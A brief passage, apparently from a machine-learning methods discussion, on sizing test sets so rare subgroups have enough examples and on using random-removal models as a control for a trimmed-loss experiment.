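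The test set also needs enough rare cases. A random test set of 10,000 examples includes about 500 from a group that makes up 5% of the data. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for that group is about 2 points, so a 10-point drop would be easy to see. A group that makes up 0.1% would have only about ten examples, so the developer would have to collect more from that group.

A useful control is to train another model with the same number of examples removed at random. In the million-example case, random removal would take about 1,000 examples from the rare group, compared with 12,000 under the trimmed loss. Feldman and Zhang used this control in their ImageNet experiment.
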